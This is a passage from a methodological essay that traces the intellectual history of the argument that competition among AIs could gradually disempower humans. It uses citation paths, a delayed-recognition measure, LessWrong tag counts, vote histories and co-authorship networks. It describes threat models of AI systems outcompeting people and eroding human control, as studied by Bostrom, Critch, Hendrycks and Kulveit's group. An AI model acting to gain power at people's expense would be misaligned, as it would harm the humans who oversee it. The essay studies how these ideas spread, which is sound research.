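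The lead of 14 to 12 means little because adding up weights favours long chains. The higher-scoring chain also includes a self-citation and a background citation of Alexander. The exercise identifies two plausible routes to investigate, one through Bostrom's article and the other through Alexander and Critch, but it cannot show that anyone learned the selection argument through either.

### Measuring delayed recognition

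Ke and co-authors proposed a measure in 2015 for papers that attract little notice for years and then become popular. It compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from the year of publication to the year in which citations peak:

B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here t is the number of years since publication, m is the value of t when yearly citations peak, cₜ is the number of citations in year t, and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m. B is zero if citations rise in a straight line and large if they stay low for years before climbing steeply. Dividing by cₜ gives extra weight to years with few citations, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero.

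Take an imaginary early chapter on the selection argument. All the citation counts here are illustrative.

| Year after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Straight line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Added to B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 7 | 2.6 | 0 |

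B is 53.6. Ke and co-authors also define an awakening year, when the citation curve is farthest from the line. In this example it is year 8, when the chapter is 14 citations below the line, and citations start to climb immediately afterwards.

The measure is unstable when citation counts are small. If one more paper had cited the chapter in year 7, that year's contribution would have fallen from 13 to 6 and B would have dropped to 46.6. Many early works on AI competition probably received only a few relevant citations a year, so one citation missed in a search could noticeably change the result.

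The growth of the field creates a bigger problem. Suppose the field's output rises at a steady percentage rate from 10 documents in 2010 to 150 in 2023, roughly the growth Jehn and colleagues found, and a fifth of each year's documents cite the same old article. The article's yearly citations rise from 2 to 30, and B for those years is about 10. If we instead use citations per hundred documents, the article gets 20 every year and B is zero. Only the second calculation distinguishes delayed recognition from the null hypothesis.

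*Existential Risks* would be a poor test even with complete yearly counts. Jehn and colleagues name it among the most prominent works in the field and suggest that newer branches of the literature link back to the founding texts mainly for their definitions. Bostrom's article introduced the term "existential risk", so a rise in its citations would mostly reflect the spread of the term. The 2004 chapter would make a better test because it has no such famous definition. For either work, coders should first read the citing passages, then calculate B only from citations that concern selection or gradual loss.

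### What citation databases miss

OpenAlex, the open catalogue that Jehn and colleagues used, makes large counts much easier, but a search finds only documents that are in the catalogue and whose records match the search terms. They searched for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or available full text. The search returned 3,437 documents, and they based their review on the 1,105 that remained after several rounds of filtering. They excluded, for example, documents on "existential risk" in the context of an illness.

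The search also misses relevant work. Hanson wrote his 1994 and 1998 papers before Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", so a search for that term is unlikely to find them. Later authors can also make the selection argument without using either phrase. Jehn and colleagues downloaded their data on 3 July 2024, too early to include *Gradual Disempowerment*, the multi-agent report or anything from 2026.

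Blog posts cause a different kind of gap in citation data. A citation database stores a citation as a link between two records, so if a post has no record, the database doesn't count citations to it, even when they appear in a paper's reference list. It also omits any links in the post.

At least five of the fourteen works on the broad list are blog or forum posts: Alexander's two essays, Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, Dafoe's piece on AI governance and Critch's 2021 post. A database with no records for these posts would show Kulveit and colleagues citing four early works instead of six, and Collins citing none.

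The gap could also determine which of the two main paths appears dominant. Without records for *Meditations on Moloch* and Critch's posts, the path through Alexander and Critch disappears, leaving only the one through *Existential Risks*. The history then looks more academic than it was, with Bostrom at its centre and the forum writers missing. Some later papers that cited a post would also seem to have no link to the early line.

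For a question this narrow, it is safer to use a database only to find candidate papers and to copy the references from the papers themselves. The researcher should search for terms such as "selection", "competitive pressure" and "multipolar" as well as "existential risk", and follow links in forum posts by hand. This is slow but manageable with fourteen early works and perhaps a few dozen later ones.

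## Counting forum posts

Forum posts are dated, so anyone can count how many on a given topic appeared each year, including posts that citation databases miss. The count shows how much people wrote, but it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to interest in the topic.

### How to build a yearly series

LessWrong users attach tags, or topic labels, to posts, and each tag has a page listing its posts. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, puts the whole list on one page with each post's date and points, the net total of readers' votes. A yearly series takes six steps:

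1. Choose the tags and search terms, and write down what counts as a match, before looking at any yearly totals.
2. Save a copy of each tag page and note the date, because the list will change.
3. Copy the posts into a table with one row each. A list by the user riceissa, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, has suitable columns: time of posting, score, title and address.
4. Remove duplicates, spam and announcements of events.
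5. Count the posts in each year, and mark the current year as incomplete.
6. Divide each count by the number of posts about AI that year.

In 2018 a user called Said published graphs of LessWrong's activity in *History of LessWrong*. Someone with access to the site's own data replied that their own graph of posts over time looked different. Spam filtering or grouping by week instead of month might explain the difference, but the discussion didn't settle it.

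Keyword searches can replace or supplement tags. Searching titles is quick but misses many posts. Of the 99 posts under LessWrong's "Moloch" tag in May 2026, only 25 have "Moloch" in the title, and Critch's 2021 post is not among those 25. Searching the full text finds more, but it also returns many posts that use the word once in passing, so somebody has to read the results.

A full-text search requires a copy of the forum. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Jan Kirchner and his co-authors downloaded every post except event announcements from GreaterWrong in March 2022. They collected the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and about 28,250 from LessWrong, and released an updated corpus that June. The corpus is useful for searching posts from before 2022, but it ends just before the years in dispute.

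### The Moloch tag year by year

LessWrong's *Moloch* tag page, named after the demon in Scott Alexander's 2014 essay, covers the selection argument but also arms races and bad incentives in general. Some posts under the tag are about cricket, prisons or voting systems, and the highest-scoring post (360 points) is about universal basic income.

Nine of the 99 posts date from before 2017, and the table shows the other 90. A post counts as about AI if its title or the site it came from refers to AI, or if it also appears on the Alignment Forum or under LessWrong's "Multipolar Scenarios" tag.

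| Year | All posts | 30 points or more | About AI | About AI, 30 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2019 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2026, to 7 May | 15 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Average, 2017–2021 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
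| Average, 2023–2025 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The average for all posts rises by about 60%, but this is weak evidence of a general rise. If posts appeared independently and at a constant rate, a rise at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But posts often come in batches. Three of the 15 posts from 2025 went up within 22 minutes of one another, and four of the eight from 2017 are chapters of one book, published over ten days. The average also doesn't show that 2020 had 14 posts, nearly as many as 2025.

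Among posts with at least 30 points, the average fell from 4.6 a year to 3.3, though chance could easily explain a fall of this size. With a threshold of ten points, the average hardly changes (6.4 and 6.3). The whole increase in the total therefore comes from posts with fewer than ten points, which rose from 3 in the first five-year period to 15 in the later three years. A researcher could report a revival by counting every post or a decline by setting the threshold at 30.

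A fixed threshold is also harder to reach in some years than in others. A commenter on Said's graphs attributed a jump in scores mostly to voting system changes that altered how users' votes for their own posts counted and increased the average weight of a vote. Older posts have also had longer to collect points. The 15 posts from early 2026 may have higher scores in a year or two, although four currently have negative scores.

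The result is clearer for posts about AI, which rise from 0.8 to 4.7 a year, while posts about everything else barely change, from 6.2 to 6.7. Nearly all of the growth under the tag therefore comes from AI posts. At the ten-point threshold, AI posts still rise from 0.8 to 3.0 a year. With the threshold at 30, only three posts remain from the earlier period and five from the later one, too few to show much.

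Some of the classifications are doubtful. "Keep humans in the loop" is probably about AI, but "The benevolence of the butcher" could be about almost anything. Dropping the three most doubtful AI posts from 2023–2025 lowers the later average to 3.7, still well above 0.8. A proper count would need a second coder.

### A possible cap on the list

A total of 99 looks suspicious because many websites stop a list at 100 items. If GreaterWrong does this, the Moloch page might omit posts, and the missing ones could all come from the same few years.

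The Moloch list has 99 posts. That is the full count and not a display limit, because other lists on the same site are longer. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* page had 135 posts in its GreaterWrong copy of May 2026, and LessWrong's *AI Governance* page had well over 100 in its copy from April 2025.

LessWrong's pages cut lists short. In autumn 2025, its page for multipolar scenarios showed 15 posts and a button to load the other 11. A program that saved the page without pressing the button would have missed about two-fifths of the posts.

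### Labels that arrive late

People often tag posts years after they appear. A LessWrong log from April 2024 shows when each post received the "Multipolar Scenarios" tag. One user had tagged five older posts in about 2022, including Critch's and one from January 2015. Counting posts by the date they were tagged would therefore make one user's labelling of old posts look like a burst of interest in 2022.

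Counting by publication date avoids that mistake, but the totals still change when posts are tagged late. A post from December 2020 received the tag only in April 2024, which raised the 2020 count from three to four. Another, from June 2022, is missing from the log but appears in a copy from April 2025, so it went untagged for at least 22 months. Posts can also disappear from the list. "Institutions Cannot Restrain Dark-Triad AI Exploitation" is in the log but was no longer on the list a year later.

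Counts for the most recent years are the least complete, because readers have had less time to label those posts. Only three posts from the first months of 2026 carry the regulation tag, compared with 35 from 2025. AI regulation was still in the news, so late labelling or a switch to another tag is a more likely explanation than a loss of interest.

*Understanding AI alignment research* ran into a similar problem with papers. Its first count showed a steep drop in alignment papers on arXiv after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing. Kirchner and his co-authors suspected that the drop came from their collection, which extended a bibliography from 2020. They trained a program to use titles and abstracts to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cited, and ran it on arXiv's AI section. After they added the papers that scored above 75%, the drop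 disappeared, and the number of papers rose about as fast as that of forum posts.

Late labelling may also help explain why newer posts under the Moloch tag have fewer points. People who label old posts probably choose the ones they remember, which tend to be good. Authors label their own posts whether or not anyone likes them, and they applied the tag in at least 14 of the 17 taggings in the Alignment Forum's *Moloch* log, which covers April 2023 to early 2025. So the earlier years may contain mostly posts that readers thought worth labelling, while the later years also include less popular ones.

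Repeating the count a year later and comparing the totals for the same years would show how large this effect is. Until then, the totals for the last two years are provisional.

### Old topics under new names

Posts on a topic can also stop appearing under a tag because people have started calling the topic something else. Kulveit and colleagues also posted their 2025 paper on LessWrong, but the post isn't on the April 2025 Multipolar list or the May 2026 Moloch list. Two related posts, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, are missing from the Moloch list too.

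Only five AI posts carried the Moloch tag in 2025, so adding these three could raise that year's total to eight. A researcher who relied on the tag would miss the best-known text of the revival and many of the replies to it. The first of the two related posts describes people voluntarily giving AIs more and more power, and the second mentions "structural and competitive dynamics", so both are still close to the old subject.

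A search should include old and new names together, such as "Moloch", "multipolar", "gradual disempowerment", "ascended economy", "competitive pressure" and any other terms found in the posts. Each new term has to be searched for in every year. If a researcher adds "gradual disempowerment" without also looking for older phrases with the same meaning, the results will show an apparent revival in 2025 because the phrase became popular then.

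One way to test the search is to check whether it finds works that belong in the results. Neither tag includes Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, which was on the Alignment Forum in 2019, though the Multipolar list has a later post summarising the discussion of it. Because the search misses both this post and Kulveit's work, it is not yet ready to be used for counting.

### The Multipolar Scenarios tag

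The "Multipolar Scenarios" tag is smaller than the Moloch tag but closer to the subject. In April 2025 LessWrong listed 25 posts under it: one from 2015, four from 2020, one from 2021, four from 2022, seven from 2023, six from 2024 and two from early 2025. By autumn 2025 there were 26. The average rose from one post a year in 2017–2021 to 6.5 a year in 2023 and 2024, about the same proportional increase as for AI posts under the Moloch tag.

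The two tags share only four posts, so combining them gives a fuller picture of the AI posts:

| Year | Moloch, about AI | Multipolar Scenarios | Combined, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2023 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 2024 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 (to April) | 7 |

Posts under both tags suggest that writing about competing AIs increased from around 2022 or 2023, but the year depends on the list. If sustained attention means at least five posts a year for two years running, it began in 2022 on the combined list, in 2023 on the Multipolar list alone, and in 2025 on the Moloch list, because that list had only four AI posts in 2024. With a threshold of four, the Moloch date would be 2023.

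The combined list has no posts from 2016, 2017 or 2019. This is some evidence that discussion on LessWrong was not continuous, though the site was nearly inactive in 2016, and people may have labelled few posts from those years.

### Correcting for growth

The increase may only reflect general growth in AI writing. *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by a member of the LessWrong team, reports that no major topic accounted for more than 30% of the site's posts in 2021, but that from April 2022 posts about AI rose sharply while other topics stayed roughly constant. The post links the rise to two alarming essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the release of new AI systems, and programmes bringing more people into alignment research.

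Posts under the Moloch tag show the same pattern: more about AI, and about as many on everything else. This is what the null hypothesis predicts. To test it, we need to know how the topic's share changed:

change in share = growth of the topic ÷ growth of all AI posts

AI posts under the Moloch tag grew about 5.8-fold, from 0.8 a year to 4.7. The topic's share of all AI posts on LessWrong stayed the same if the total grew by the same factor, and fell if the total grew more. No published series gives the number of AI posts for every year since 2017, so any estimate of the share has to rely on substitutes.

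One substitute is the share of LessWrong posts that are about AI. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a discussion from April 2025, one participant guessed that governance and outreach made up about 15% of all submissions. The same person sorted a list of AI posts and judged 34% of them to be clearly about governance. If both figures are right, about 44% of the site's posts were about AI (0.15 ÷ 0.34).

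The number of posts on other topics stayed roughly constant, so we can estimate the growth in AI posts from the ratio of AI posts to other posts. With AI at 44% of posts, that ratio is 0.79 (0.44 ÷ 0.56). If AI averaged 30% in 2017–2021, the ratio was 0.43, so AI posts grew only 1.8 times and the topic's share of AI posts tripled. If AI averaged 12%, AI posts grew 5.8 times and the topic's share did not change. The result depends almost entirely on the 2017–2021 percentage, which nobody seems to have published.

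A researcher could estimate the number of AI posts in each year by drawing 100 of that year's posts at random and multiplying the share about AI by the year's total. If 40 of the 100 were about AI, the true share would probably be between 30% and 50%. Deciding which posts count may be a bigger problem than sampling error. Another participant in the governance discussion classified the same list by title and put only 12% to 15% of it under governance, less than half the first estimate.

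The regulation tag is another substitute, though it shares some of the Moloch tag's faults because it comes from the same month's copy of the same site. It has 7 posts from 2017–2021 and 112 from 2023–2025, a 27-fold rise in the yearly average. AI posts under the Moloch tag fell from 57 per 100 regulation posts in the earlier period to 12.5 in the later one. This comparison exaggerates the topic's relative decline, because regulation was an unusually fast-growing subject, with bills and executive orders to discuss.

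The Alignment Forum gives the best denominator we found, because we can count both the posts on the topic and all posts there. The forum's page for Moloch listed two posts in October 2025, and the LessWrong tag for multipolar scenarios included nine posts from the forum. Critch's post is on both lists, so the total is ten. Five of them appeared before March 2022, when Kirchner and his co-authors counted 2,138 posts on the forum. Those five made up about 0.23% of the posts, or one in 430.

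The other five appeared afterwards. The share rose only if the forum published fewer than 2,138 posts between March 2022 and October 2025, or about 600 a year. *Understanding AI alignment research* found that output had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. If the forum had stayed at 400 posts a year, the topic's share would have risen to 0.35%, but at 800 it would have fallen to 0.17%. With only five posts in each period, either change could easily be due to chance.

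There is good evidence that people wrote more about competing AIs after 2022, but not that the topic took up a larger share of AI writing. These counts don't refute the null hypothesis. A proper test would need the yearly number of AI posts and a search that includes the gradual disempowerment posts.

### Votes on Critch's post

Counts of new posts don't show whether people were still reading the old ones. Votes give some idea, because readers can vote on a post at any time. LessWrong shows only the current score, so past scores have to come from saved copies of its pages.

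Critch's post had 271 points in a copy of his profile page that a search index dates to May 2024. Later scores come from copies of the two tag pages. The table compares these scores with those of *Meditations on Moloch* on LessWrong's *Eldritch Analogies* page and, in the last row, on the Moloch page.

| Date of copy | Critch's post (2021) | *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 271 | not found |
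| April 2025 | 282 | 195 |
| Autumn 2025 | 285 | 201 |
| May 2026 | 290 | 218 |

Critch's post had 93% of its present score by May 2024. It gained 19 points over the next two years, less than one a month. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in the first of those years, when the post gained 11 points. Even if the paper brought in every new vote, its effect on the score was small. The post's comment count rose only from 64 in 2024 to 65 in 2026.

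Other old posts show how much scores normally drift. Critch's post gained 8 points between April 2025 and May 2026, while Alexander's essay gained 23. *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky's 2007 essay about evolution, rose from 213 points to 234 between April and autumn 2025 on the LessWrong page for eldritch analogies. On the Multipolar page, 12 of the 15 posts shown in autumn 2025 had the same score as in April. Critch's post therefore gained more than most posts on the Multipolar page but much less than the site's classics, and there is no sign that readers were rediscovering it.

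A vote from a user with high standing on the site can be worth several points, so a gain of three may come from one person. A more serious problem is that the scores don't show how votes accumulated over the post's first three years. Readers may have given it most of its 271 points within weeks, or there may have been a second wave of votes in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Copies of the page from 2021, 2022 and 2023 would show which happened, and an internet archive may well have some.

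### Attention without descent

Counts of posts and votes can help show when people paid attention to the argument, but not where later writers got it. The total for 2023 would be 12 posts whether all or none of them had linked to Bostrom, Alexander or Critch.

A commenter on *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* made the same complaint, writing that most LessWrong posts neither cite related work nor explain how they differ from it. The commenter usually stopped reading when an idea looked familiar, because they couldn't tell whether the writer knew the earlier work and had something to add, knew it and wanted to explain it better, or was "reinventing the wheel".

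Forum writers leave out links even to work they know well, so a missing link in a forum post is weaker evidence of reinvention than a missing citation in a paper. Links that do appear are still informative and can be coded with the same scheme as citations. The combined list has only 32 posts from 2022 to 2025, so two coders can read them all in full. They can also read the comments, where readers sometimes point out an older version of the argument.

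## Following the authors

Critch had a direct link to Bostrom, although the citations in his 2021 post connect it to Bostrom and Hanson mainly through Scott Alexander. Nine months before the post, Critch and David Krueger published the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. In its acknowledgements, Critch thanks 18 people, including Bostrom, for uninterrupted conversations of at least three hours each about existential risk from AI.

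Authors don't cite everyone who has influenced them, so bylines and acknowledgements often reveal this kind of contact when citations don't. They also help trace the influences on the best-known paper of the revival.

### *The Choice Transition*

*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't cite Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, but Raymond Douglas, one of its two lead authors, knew Alexander's idea. Two months earlier, in *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024), he and Cotton-Barratt had explained how their own concept relates to Moloch. Douglas posts as "Raymond D", so a search for his surname could miss the essay.

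Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that evolution, markets and arms races shape history without anyone choosing the result. A "choice transition" would happen if some person, group or AI gained enough foresight and coordination to control which new forces emerge, and so could keep that control permanently. A democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate might manage this, not just a dictator. They write that the transition would roughly correspond to the "terminal decline of Moloch".

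AI might bring the transition closer by improving foresight and coordination, or it might hinder it. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D make a selection argument for the second possibility. A company can currently pursue its owners' and employees' values and still succeed, partly because rivals can't easily expand and partly because people with consciences run those rivals too. Companies led by AI might have neither limitation. Competition would then favour efficiency and growth much more strongly, and anyone who used power for other purposes would find it harder to keep that power.

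They knew about Moloch, but in a footnote to this passage they credit a colleague, Rudolf Laine, with the point that competition between highly optimised AI systems could produce new forces. Laine also commented on their drafts. This leaves open where he got the idea.

Under the coding scheme, the comparison with Moloch counts as a contrast, so the essay scores 2 out of 21 on the strict list. According to its acknowledgements, the ideas were first developed at a residency on AI futures in 2022, and Cotton-Barratt shared slides in summer 2023, before Douglas joined him. Some of the thinking is therefore about two years older than the published essay, although Laine's point may have come later.

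Comments can also show what influenced an author. When the LessWrong discussion of *The Choice Transition* turned to C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which contains a similar idea, one of the essay's authors confirmed that Lewis had influenced the writing.

### Kulveit before 2022

The agents in Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) are parts of a single human mind, not competing AIs. One part might keep track of hunger, for example, and another of social status. Kulveit argues that a person made up of such parts may not have one consistent set of goals for an AI to learn. A title search for "multi-agent" would wrongly count the post as a forerunner of the selection argument.

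Kulveit comes closer in one remark in it, where he writes that, for ideas that spread from person to person, humans are "just a substrate, and not necessarily the best one". He adds, more speculatively, that an AI that learned these ideas and greatly amplified them might set off evolutionary processes that are hard to predict. This resembles the account of culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Selection among ideas falls outside the selection argument as defined here, but the remark suggests that Kulveit had been thinking in evolutionary terms for at least six years.

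Kulveit thanks Alexey Turchin, who co-wrote the 2018 classification of AI risks that included Alexander's ascended economy. He could have heard of the idea from Turchin, though the acknowledgement doesn't mention what they discussed. A proper check would cover all of Kulveit's pre-2022 posts, including their links and comments.

### Who appears in each period

The table combines bylines with acknowledgements. A dash means that the person has no entry for that period in the works checked.

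| Person | Before 2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Wrote four works on the broad list | Wrote about cultural drift (2023 and 2024) |
| Nick Bostrom | Wrote three works on the broad list; Critch thanks him (2020) | – |
| Andrew Critch | Co-wrote ARCHES (2020); wrote the production web post (2021) | Co-wrote *TASRA* (2023); wrote about industrial dehumanization (2024) |
| David Krueger | Co-wrote ARCHES (2020) | Co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) |
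| Stuart Russell | Co-wrote a paper with Critch (2017); Critch thanks him (2020) | Co-wrote *TASRA* (2023) |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Kulveit (2018) and Critch (2020) thank him | Co-wrote *The Choice Transition* (2024); Kulveit and colleagues thank him (2025) |
| Carl Shulman | Co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* with Bostrom and Armstrong | Kulveit and colleagues thank him (2025) |
| Jan Kulveit | Wrote about parts of the mind (2018) | Co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) |
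| Raymond Douglas | – | Co-wrote *The Choice Transition* (2024) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | – | Wrote about accumulative risk (2024) |
| Dan Hendrycks | – | Wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) |

Two recent articles by Hanson also connect the two periods. He argues that cultures now face less pressure to keep practices that serve people well, and so may drift towards catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues cite both articles, but their score for citing early works doesn't count these citations because the articles appeared after the cutoff.

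### The returning-author share

A returning author is someone who wrote a work on the broad list and then a later work on the subject. The share of returning authors can be calculated in two ways:

share by paper = later works with at least one returning author ÷ all later works

share by author = returning authors ÷ all people who wrote the later works

The calculation below uses six later works that warn of competition among AIs or a gradual loss of control. It leaves out Jedlička's critique and Collins's reading list, which mainly discuss other people's arguments.

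| Later work | Authors | Returning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks (2023) | 1 | 0 |
| Critch and Russell (2023) | 2 | 1 (Critch) |
| Kasirzadeh (2024) | 1 | 0 |
| Critch's post of 2024 | 1 | 1 (Critch) |
| *The Choice Transition* (2024) | 2 | 0 |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1 (Krueger) |

Three of the six works (50%) have a returning author, but only two of their eleven authors (18%), Critch and Krueger, are returning. Counting by paper therefore makes a stronger case for continuity than counting by author does.

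Critch has a large effect on both figures:

| Version of the count | Share by paper | Share by author |
|---|---|---|
| Broad list | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Broad list, without Critch | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Strict list | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Strict list, without Critch | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Broad list, with Hanson's two articles on cultural drift | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

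Excluding Critch removes his 2024 post and leaves Russell as the only author of *TASRA*. The strict list then has no returning authors. Krueger doesn't count there because ARCHES is only on the broad list.

Adding a report with many authors has the opposite effect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has 44 authors, including Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, so adding it would bring in 42 new people. If none of them wrote an early work, the share by author would fall from 18% to 4%, while the share by paper would fall only to 43%.

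Even a stable figure would need to be compared with the figure for AI safety as a whole, because the field has grown so fast that most recent authors on any topic are likely to be newcomers. An 18% share would suggest unusual continuity if the share across the field were 5%, but not if it were 30%.

### What a name can prove

A returning author almost certainly knows the earlier work, at least the part they wrote. But *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, including Krueger, and its byline marks Kulveit and Douglas as equal lead contributors. The byline doesn't show who proposed the selection step or whether Krueger contributed to it.

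The share can also miss people who matter. Cotton-Barratt wrote nothing on the broad list, so he counts as a newcomer. But Kulveit thanked him in 2018, and Critch thanked him in 2020. He then wrote an essay with Douglas, and Kulveit and colleagues thanked him in 2025. He may have carried more ideas between these groups than either returning author.

Acknowledgements show that people were in contact, but some are much more specific than others. In ARCHES, Critch says his long conversations helped in "forming the ideas", while he and Krueger thank Allan Dafoe for editorial feedback. The credit to Laine identifies a particular point. Kulveit and colleagues thank Shulman and Cotton-Barratt only for "helpful conversations and feedback", which could mean anything from suggesting the central argument to correcting a nearly finished draft.

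Hendrycks wrote his paper alone and thanks eight people for help and feedback. None of the eight wrote a work on the broad list, and none appears in the acknowledgements of ARCHES, *The Choice Transition* or *Gradual Disempowerment*. This fits independent reinvention better than close contact with the early writers. The evidence is weak because people leave names out of acknowledgements, and because Hendrycks had some acquaintance with Bostrom's work, since he cites Bostrom's 2003 article on what is lost by delaying new technology.

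### Institutions and funders

Several institutions link the earlier and later authors. Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, introduces Kulveit as a former research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded and directed. Kulveit worked there on AI alignment, existential risk and macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect the very long run. He has very likely come across Bostrom's writing on competition.

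According to his LessWrong profile, Critch works part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. He also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that Kulveit named in 2018 as an inspiration for his ideas about the mind. This shows that Critch and Kulveit shared an environment, but it has no obvious connection with the selection argument.

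There is less evidence about funders. Critch volunteers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Critch and Krueger thank Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, for comments on ARCHES. None of the acknowledgements discussed here mentions a grant, so a researcher would have to search the funders' own records.

Such links may also be too common to tell us much. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the overlapping groups concerned with AI safety form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Suppose that 80% of authors who know the earlier line of work have an institutional link to one of its writers, but so do 60% of those who don't. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that an author knew the earlier work should then raise that estimate only to 57% after finding a link.

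### Mapping who writes with whom

*What holds AI safety together?* (2026) examines co-authorship across the field. Anna Thieser and a fellow social science PhD student collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and linked every pair of people who had written a paper together. They weighted each link by 1/√(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors, so that papers with many authors didn't dominate the network. For example, a two-person paper creates a link of weight 1, while a six-person paper links each pair with a weight of about 0.45.

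Co-authorship linked more than 95% of the authors in a single group. The study measured betweenness, or how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. People with more than one affiliation across the papers made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Many had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers, but universities were more central because the companies collaborated less with outsiders.

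The same method works on the eleven people who wrote the six later works, with ARCHES and the multi-agent report added as extra links. All but Hendrycks form one connected group. Krueger alone connects Critch and Russell to the rest of the group, so he lies on the shortest chain for 14 of the 36 pairs that don't include him, more than anyone else. Whether the network looks continuous therefore depends on one person's decision to join a paper.

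Readers of the larger study objected to its sample. Thieser and her co-author had chosen the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their choices against four reading lists, one from a textbook by Hendrycks. One reader thought 200 papers was too few and pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellowships often borrow mentors from universities, which might make universities look more central than they are. Thieser agreed that this needed checking.

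Another reader wanted a citation network as well, arguing that the hand-picked papers represented what certain people regard as the canon, whereas *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one paper in the sample, has about 5,000 papers citing it. Thieser replied that they were studying collaboration rather than influence. They had seriously considered using citations, but citations were hard to adjust for a paper's age and more ambiguous in meaning than a shared byline.

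That is a reasonable choice for their purpose, but a study of whether later authors drew on earlier ones needs both kinds of data. A canon is also unlikely to include somebody who worked out the argument in isolation, so it is a poor place to look for reinvention. The list of papers is public, however, and could provide the missing benchmark for the returning-author share.

A larger sample, chosen by venue, looks less unified. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. These findings are compatible with the smaller study because that study covers only safety, and because a few papers are enough to connect two large groups.

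Neither sample would reveal much about where the selection argument came from. All seven works on the strict list have a single author, so they create no co-authorship links. Hanson and Bostrom exchanged ideas for years, but the evidence is in their citations, acknowledgements and mailing-list messages.

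## Telling independent reinvention from uncredited borrowing

Hendrycks thanks none of the early writers in his 2023 paper, and the co-authorship network showed no link between him and the other later writers. Both suggest that he reached the selection argument on his own. But he had co-written a paper with Andrew Critch in 2020.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* tests how well language models predict people's moral judgements, so it has little to do with competition among AIs. It has seven authors and came out in August 2020, two months after Critch and Krueger published ARCHES. Adding it to the network connects Hendrycks to everyone else through Critch.

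A citation may be missing because the author reinvented the idea or because they borrowed it without credit. To tell which, a researcher can check whether the author had been exposed to the earlier work, whether the texts share unusual details, whether both could have drawn on an older source, and what authors and readers say about where the ideas came from.

### What Hendrycks had met by 2022

Hendrycks worked with Critch on moral judgements, but they may not have discussed competition, so the references in Hendrycks's other papers are worth checking. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide to analysing existential risk from AI. None of its 68 references is ARCHES, Critch's 2021 post or Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. Critch appears twice and Christiano once, each time as a co-author of a technical paper.

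Hendrycks and Mazeika's reference list has four entries for Nick Bostrom, two of them for the same 2019 article. Another is *Existential Risks* (2002), which they cite for a single word, "differentially", when urging researchers to improve safety without also making AI more capable. The appendix to *Existential Risks* contains Bostrom's eleven-step argument about evolution, so Hendrycks had cited a work containing the selection argument a year before he published his own version. He may never have read the appendix, since people often cite an article for a familiar term without reading all of it.

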